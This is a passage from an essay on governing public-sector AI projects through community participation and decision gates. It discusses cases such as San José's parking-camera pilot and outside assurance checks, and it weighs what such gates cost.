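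Mushkani and colleagues come closer to a full set of gates. Besides the community veto, their plan has teams decide how long a model remains valid and what would trigger its withdrawal or redesign. After launch, a citizens' assembly or standing committee could recommend suspending or retiring the model. The plan came from four workshops with 20 researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates in Montréal, none of whom took part as ordinary citizens. Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the plan in practice, and that a community veto might conflict with an organisation's own lines of accountability.

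These proposals give much more detail about what to discuss, and with whom, than about what result should end a project. This is understandable, because a limit that suits a welfare model would not suit a parking camera. But an organisation could follow most of this guidance carefully and never have to stop a project.

### Do such assessments change decisions?

No study has compared projects that used one of these frameworks with similar projects that did not. Kawakami and colleagues describe how they developed their guidebook but do not test how it affects agencies' decisions, although the agencies planned to try it. The best evidence comes from a few individual projects.

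Discord, a messaging platform, worked with ECNL in 2023 and 2024 on models that detect abuse and harassment, especially of teenagers. ECNL and SocietyInside say that starting at the ideas stage let ECNL influence several products, but also meant there was less to show people and less sense of direction. In the same period, Amsterdam consulted residents about "scan bikes", which use image recognition in public spaces, and residents said they valued being able to influence the design. Both accounts come from an organisation that took part, and neither shows how the projects would have turned out without that involvement.

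In July 2023 the city council of San José, California, told staff to test whether cameras on a city vehicle could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The companies involved trained their software to recognise tents and vehicles that people were living in, as well as potholes and illegal dumping. During the pilot, the research institute Data & Society met residents and community groups to assess the project's likely effects. Many feared that the city would use the technology to punish homeless people instead of helping them find housing.

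Then the *Guardian* reported on the pilot, which drew a fierce public reaction. The city dropped its plan to detect tents and lived-in vehicles and focused on road safety. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025), which describes the project from Data & Society's side, attributes the change mostly to the newspaper's report. Residents had raised many of the same concerns in the assessment, but nothing obliged the city to act on them.

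The assessment had some influence, even if it did not make the city stop. It found that residents wanted road safety, which may have helped the city decide what to do instead. Young and Kneese recommend reporting findings directly to senior officials and doing more of the process in public. City staff told them that an earlier public assessment could have answered some of the concerns in the article. A decision gate would have gone further by requiring a named person to respond to the residents before anyone trained the software to recognise tents.

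Data & Society's later guidance for city staff, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), recommends asking for public input while a project is still an idea. It also includes sessions for the supplier search, the pilot and its assessment. The toolkit is based on 18 months of trials. Its process does not measure how a system changes people's lives.

Another approach is to bring in outside examiners. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure for this in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. The examiners interview everyone from senior leaders to affected people and grade each stage of a project on a four-level scale. They grade the process separately from its results, so a team can't pass just by holding the right meetings. The researchers tried the procedure on a large company's tool for labelling business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating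 housing help, then asked six experts for their opinion.

The company had built its tool under pressure from leaders who wanted to be seen using AI. The designer described it as "something that no one was asking for". Kim and colleagues conclude that an organisation that can run only a few outside checks should probably check the project's purpose first. Doing so can prevent expensive work, and the people who chose the goal are still there to explain it. The housing project had already gone through three versions of its team.

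This test was limited because Kim and colleagues examined both systems after the main choices had been made, when the procedure could no longer change them. One system was already out of use. They also interviewed no one who needed housing. One employee thought such people might not understand the questions, which suggests that the interviews would need rewriting before affected people could use them to make their views heard.

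### Power after deployment

Some researchers think the larger problem comes after launch. An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system’s entire lifecycle*, argues that many projects involve communities early and then lose touch with them. Its author, who has done fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, has seen even extensive participation break down at launch. Control returns to whoever built or paid for the system, which may then spread to uses nobody discussed. The earlier consultation can even make this easier, because officials can point to it when someone objects.

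The article uses "early" to mean design, data collection and model development, so it does not contradict the finding that people rarely help set a project's goal. Communities may have some say in the middle of a project but little when its goal is set or at the end.

The article proposes giving people lasting authority over the system, based on the way communities have managed shared fisheries and forests. In Malawi, the author's team is building a voice-based system for reporting crises, with community councils overseeing its data, updates and deployment. Travel, translation and payments to participants have cost more than a typical AI development budget allows. Councils also take time to meet, while emergencies require quick decisions. The project, which the article describes as an early experiment, does not yet show that such councils produce better systems.

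A second argument is that some of a system's effects cannot be known before launch. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reality Check* that most AI tests measure a system's immediate output, such as whether an answer is accurate, and cannot show what happens when people come to rely on the system. In the welfare office, a caseworker might question the first ten flags and accept the next hundred without reading the files, which no test on old applications would reveal.

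Schwartz and colleagues recommend field tests, in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system repeatedly over days or weeks in a protected setting. The city could give caseworkers fictional applications for a month, some with scores and some without, and see how the scores changed their judgement. It would then learn some things at the test gate that it would normally learn only after launch. The test would not reveal slower effects, such as families who stop applying because they have heard about the model. *Reality Check* also focuses on measurement, so its proposals would not give anyone the power to act on the results.

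Decision gates can address both concerns if approval at deployment is temporary. In the welfare project, approval expires after twelve months, so the model stops unless the committee renews it. The panel of applicants can suspend the model sooner. This shifts the burden to the model's supporters, since critics usually have to organise a campaign to end a running system. The contract has to include the panel's right to suspend the model, and the office has to keep enough trained staff to manage without it. Money for the panel should come from the operating budget, because a two-year grant may run out while the model is still in use.

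The review should also return to the first question, because error rates alone don't show whether the model is still needed. Suppose the reworded form has cut overpayments from 1,000 a year to 550. The model may be as accurate as before, but there is now much less for it to find, and cheaper random checks might be enough.

### What the gates cost

Six gates would be excessive for many projects. A tool that sorts the office's internal mail might need only one short discussion and a named person to receive complaints. For a riskier project on a small budget, the earlier toy calculation favours consulting the public at goal-setting and again during the pilot. Some work can continue while a gate is pending, but signing a contract or announcing a launch date should wait, because either would make it harder to say no.

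Participants also get tired. Data & Society's toolkit suggests two 90-minute sessions, one to introduce AI and one to discuss the system. If the city repeated both at all six gates, each person would spend 18 hours in sessions. Holding the introduction once would reduce that to 10.5 hours, and dividing the gates among several groups would reduce it further. The toolkit also recommends payment, interpreters and childcare. People may still stop coming if nothing changes, so the office should begin each meeting by reporting what it did in response to the last one.

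Organisations may refuse any outside check. One of the experts Kim and colleagues interviewed could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to one. A city could make an outside check a condition of funding, but a private company would probably agree only under pressure from a regulator or a large customer.

The most serious risk is losing a useful system. Suppose 120 cities each run a pilot like the one above. In 90 of them the model's true gap is a tolerable 1.25 points, and in 30 it is 5 points. With the error rates given earlier, the pilot gate stops 25 of the 30 bad models, but also about 9 of the 90 good ones. Whether the gate is worth having depends on what the models do. If a bad model causes needless investigations and a good one only saves some staff time, it probably is. If a good model finds thousands of hungry families, losing nine such models is a grave harm,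 and the cities should run larger pilots or accept a wider gap.

Stopping a project is seldom final, which reduces this harm. A good model that fails a pilot by chance can return after a second one, and a family that missed payments can receive them late. But late payments don't undo months without food, and a wrongly investigated applicant can't get that time back either. The committee should therefore see estimates of the harm from waiting and from going ahead side by side.

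The opposite danger is a gate that never stops a project. Kim and colleagues worry that organisations will use assessments to look responsible, and suggest publishing the reports regularly. The number of projects stopped is an ambiguous measure, because a strict gate may discourage people from submitting weak proposals. A city could learn more by occasionally sending its committee a disguised version of a project that failed elsewhere, such as a health programme that uses past spending to measure need. If the committee approves it, the city has found a fault in its gate without harming any patients.
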